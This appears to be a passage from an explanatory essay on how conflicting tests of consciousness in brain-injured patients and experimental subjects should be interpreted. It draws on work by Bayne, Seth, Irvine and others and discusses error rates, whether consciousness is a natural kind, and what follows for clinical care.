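When someone passes one test and fails another, Bayne and colleagues recommend first asking whether the failed test applies to this person and whether the examiner used it properly. If a patient is deaf, failing a test that uses sounds is uninformative. It is also worth asking whether a test applies when someone passes it. Following commands is good evidence of consciousness in people, but Bayne and colleagues think it would be implausible to treat it as reliable evidence in an AI system. Even in people there may be exceptions, since some patients follow commands during absence seizures, brief epileptic episodes in which they otherwise seem unaware. But these patients seem to manage only well-practised movements, such as walking or clenching a fist, and it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious.

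The second step is to weigh the error rates. If the patient who can imagine things on request fails the story test, either the imagery test has passed an unconscious patient or the story test has missed a conscious one. Doctors should ask which is more likely, given what they know about both tests in this and similar groups. Bayne and colleagues admit that well-founded starting probabilities are hard to find, but think the method at least makes researchers state their assumptions.

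The first step makes sense on any view, but the second assumes that there is a fact about whether the patient is conscious and that both tests are meant to detect it. A "false positive" is a pass by someone who is unconscious, so a pass can't be a false positive if there is no fact about whether the patient is conscious.

In the single-scale example, the second step requires the researcher to draw a line somewhere, for example at 0.5, to calculate error rates. A patient who passes only the easy test then has a 50% chance of being conscious, because half of the patients between 0.3 and 0.7 are above the line. That would be the right answer if consciousness began at 0.5. But if the scale measures degrees of consciousness, the researcher has replaced a known fact, that the patient is between 0.3 and 0.7, with uncertainty about whether the patient is conscious.

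### What each measure takes for granted

Whether two tests target the same fact may depend on which theory of consciousness is true. Seth and colleagues sorted measures of people's awareness of particular things by the theory each presupposes. They argue that anyone who trusts one of these measures without reservation also accepts its theory.

| Measure | When a person counts as conscious of something | What complete trust in the measure assumes |
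|---|---|---|
| Choice tests | They choose correctly more often than chance | Consciousness is the ability to tell things apart |
| Strategic control | They can use or avoid using information as instructed | Conscious information is available to many mental processes |
| Reports and confidence ratings | They say they are aware of it, or are more confident when they are right | A mental state is conscious if the person is aware of being in it |
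| Bets | They bet more when they are right | The same as for reports |
| Brain-wide activity | Activity spreads across much of the brain | Conscious information is available to many brain processes |

Seth and colleagues describe a conflict in a blindsight patient known as GY. He correctly said whether a stimulus had appeared in about 70% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. He then bet a small or large amount of money on his answer. When he was right, he was as likely to bet the small amount as the large one. So he was conscious of the stimulus according to his choices but not according to his bets. Calling either result an error means choosing between the first and fourth rows of the table.

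Betting isn't a neutral check on reports, either. Cautious people may bet low on something they consciously saw, and people might unconsciously learn to bet well while believing they are guessing. Seth and colleagues also found, in work then unpublished, that people can report awareness and still bet indiscriminately.

*Measures of Consciousness* (2013) points out that brain recordings often depend on controversial behavioural measures, so they are less neutral than they may seem. Researchers usually identify a brain signal of awareness by comparing trials on which people say they saw something with trials on which they say they did not. More recently, *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* concluded that researchers still have no generally accepted way to deal with conflicts between choices and reports, and may never have one that satisfies everyone.

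Some measures also assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing. The usual equations for strategic control assume that people are either clearly conscious of information or unconscious of it. Researchers who use choice tests typically take any score above chance as a sign of full consciousness. In reports, by contrast, people can distinguish a faint impression from a clear one. A study may therefore find only two categories because its measure allows no others.

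Other conflicts disappear once researchers specify what knowledge each measure tests. For example, native speakers often know that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing why. They would pass a test of whether they consciously know that it is ungrammatical, but fail one of whether they consciously know the rule it breaks. These results don't contradict each other because the tests measure different pieces of knowledge.

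Disagreement between markers can also show that one of them was tracking something other than consciousness. People usually perform better with stimuli they consciously see, so brain activity that accompanies seeing might instead be related to accurate performance. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham compared conditions in which people were equally accurate but differed in how often they reported seeing the stimulus. Activity was widespread in both conditions and differed only in one area of the left prefrontal cortex. Widespread activity may therefore accompany accurate performance even when people see the stimulus less often.

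### Does "consciousness" pick out a single thing?

In *Consciousness Science* (2011), Elizabeth Irvine argues that conflicts like these are a reason for scientists to stop using the concept of consciousness. She starts by noting that when words flash up briefly, people are more willing to report a neutral word such as "shot" than a swear word that differs from it by one letter. They may process both equally well but want to be surer before they say the swear word aloud. A report therefore depends on how well someone can detect a word and on how much evidence they want before reporting it. We could equate consciousness with the ability to detect the word or with the decision to report it, and Irvine thinks we can't determine by experiment which to choose.

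Irvine does not object to using many measures. Priming researchers, for example, measure how a briefly shown word or number affects responses to the next one. They use several tasks and record both speed and accuracy. These measures change in the same way when researchers vary how long the first item appears, and a common process can explain them all. This is good evidence that they measure the same thing.

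She finds no such agreement among measures of consciousness. Measures that rely on the same kind of behaviour agree with each other, as we would expect from what psychologists already know about that behaviour, but they don't agree with measures that rely on other kinds. Her example is the dispute over which brain wave marks awareness. Mika Koivisto and colleagues looked for the earliest difference between trials on which people saw a stimulus and trials on which they missed it, and found one that peaked at about 200 milliseconds. Dehaene's team counted only signals that split into two groups in the same way as people's reports, and settled on a later wave, the P3. The teams got different answers partly because they used different rules for what counts as a marker.

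Scientists can deal with a badly defined concept by making it more precise or dividing it into several. Irvine argues that they should instead abandon the concept of consciousness, because she thinks the measures and mechanisms have nothing in common that would justify a single name. She compares "consciousness" to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Psychologists already have names for detecting a stimulus, deciding to report it and being confident about it, and she says that calling these kinds of consciousness adds little.

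Kozuch (2013), reviewing Irvine's later book, *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept*, agrees that parts of the field fall short of normal scientific standards but thinks Irvine probably has not shown that a science of consciousness is impossible. One of Irvine's arguments is that the brain processes the same scene in several overlapping and sometimes inconsistent ways, so nothing in the brain could match the unified scene that people seem to experience. Kozuch replies that a consistent part of this processing could match it, and the rest could be unconscious.

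Bayne and Shea think that only research can settle whether consciousness is a natural kind, and they use "natural kind" broadly. On their definition, the markers must occur together for a single reason, but that reason might be that some of them help to cause others. Irvine would therefore need to rule out this possibility as well as a single central mechanism. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* likewise argues that researchers can discover whether experience always goes with cognitive access, and do not have to assume an answer at the start.

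Bayne and colleagues think the natural kind method may already have had an early success, because measures of the complexity of brain activity have done well at distinguishing global states in sleep, anaesthesia and coma. This doesn't directly contradict Irvine, because in the part of her thesis about whether measures agree, she discusses awareness of particular stimuli and sets global states aside. Both could be right, since one property might distinguish being awake or dreaming from having no experience even if no single property distinguishes seeing a word from missing it.

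Other positions lie between Irvine's and the natural kind theorists'. In a doctoral thesis, Chin (2015) argues that if scientists found several overlapping kinds among the creatures they had studied, different groups could legitimately use the concept of phenomenal consciousness for different kinds, depending on their interests. Our patient might then be conscious in one team's sense but not in another's. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that claims about consciousness can concern at least seven different things, including access, control and monitoring one's own processing. It says that in any pair of these, one can be present without the other, and that the seven are not degrees of one variable. This conflicts with the single-scale view but is compatible with a multidimensional one if several of the seven belong to consciousness.

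### Could any results count against a view?

Every view can explain one patient's split result, so a single case is weak evidence for any of them. Repeated results are more informative. Suppose ten patients each pass test 1 but fail test 2. In the two-group example, 59% of split results follow this pattern, so ten in a row would happen about once in 200 times. On a single scale with error-free tests and test 1 the easier, every split result must follow it. The ten results together therefore favour the single scale by about 200 to one, compared with less than two to one for the first result alone.

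These odds count against a version of the all-or-nothing view that assumes particular error rates. A defender could reply that test 1 never misses a conscious patient and test 2 never passes an unconscious one. Every patient with split results would then pass test 1 and fail test 2, even if consciousness had a sharp boundary. The table lists what each pattern would favour and possible alternative explanations.

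| Repeated pattern | Counts for | Counts against | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions: some patients pass only test 1 and others pass only test 2 | Two groups and imperfect tests, or several dimensions | A single scale with error-free tests | A single scale with random errors |
| A fixed order of failure: nobody passes the harder test and fails the easier one | A single scale | Independent dimensions, or two groups with errors in both directions | The harder test takes more strength or memory |
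| Stable separate groups of markers | Several dimensions, or no single thing called "consciousness" | A single scale, or two groups with independent errors | Markers in each group share a source of error, or are equally hard to pass |
| Disagreement only in intermediate cases | Borderline cases, or a single scale | Two groups with equally common errors in every kind of patient | Intermediate patients are harder to examine |
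| No structure at all: markers agree no more than chance | No single thing called "consciousness" | One property that strongly affects every marker | The markers are poor, or everyone in the study is conscious |

Two kinds of follow-up could rule out some of the explanations in the last column. One is to repeat each test over several weeks, as with the brain-injured patients, because random errors are unlikely to produce the same disagreement between markers every time.

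The other is to look for a change that reliably raises one measure while lowering another. If both measures rise with the same hidden quantity, no change in that quantity can have this effect, and random errors cannot produce it reliably. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* argues that such reversals challenge any theory that explains consciousness by a single such process, and cites an experiment by Koster and colleagues that found them. A reversal is stronger evidence against a single scale than ordinary errors in both directions are. To keep the scale, one would have to say that at least one measure also responds to something other than consciousness.

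Borderline cases are the hardest to test for. If disagreement about intermediate patients shrinks as doctors use better tests, much of it was probably error. If it remains even when each test gives consistent results, we would still need a theory of consciousness to tell whether a patient is a borderline case, is in the middle of a single scale, or has an uneven profile. Such a theory is also hard to find. McKilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that the two standard ways of making progress, testing theories and gradually refining measurements, both face serious challenges because our access to consciousness is so limited.

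No pattern in the table would refute any of the views by itself, but evidence can still count against a view. Someone who has to add a new source of error for every new pair of tests has a weaker case than someone whose view predicted the results.

### What the different readings mean for care

Doctors and families have to make decisions before this dispute is settled. Negro and Mudrik say that tests need only reduce uncertainty to a level that people can tolerate when making decisions. On the all-or-nothing view, that means deciding how probable consciousness must be before doctors treat a patient as conscious.

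That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If we judge that treating a conscious patient as unconscious is nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, we should treat patients as conscious whenever their probability of being conscious is above 0.1. The patient at 0.73 is far above this threshold, and the one who failed both tests, at 0.07, is just below it. If we judged the first mistake twenty times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.05, and we should treat even the second patient as conscious. Bayne and colleagues note that when the moral stakes are high, some people require only a low degree of confidence, or prefer tests that miss few conscious patients even if they wrongly classify more unconscious patients as conscious.

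The other readings change what doctors need to find out. Bayne and colleagues describe a view on which the moral importance of consciousness depends on how complex a creature's experiences are, so it would matter how far a patient was above the minimum. On a more popular view they describe, it depends on whether someone can have experiences that feel good or bad. Neither imagining tennis on request nor failing to follow a film shows whether a patient can have such experiences, so a doctor who held this view would want a profile that included tests for pain and pleasure.
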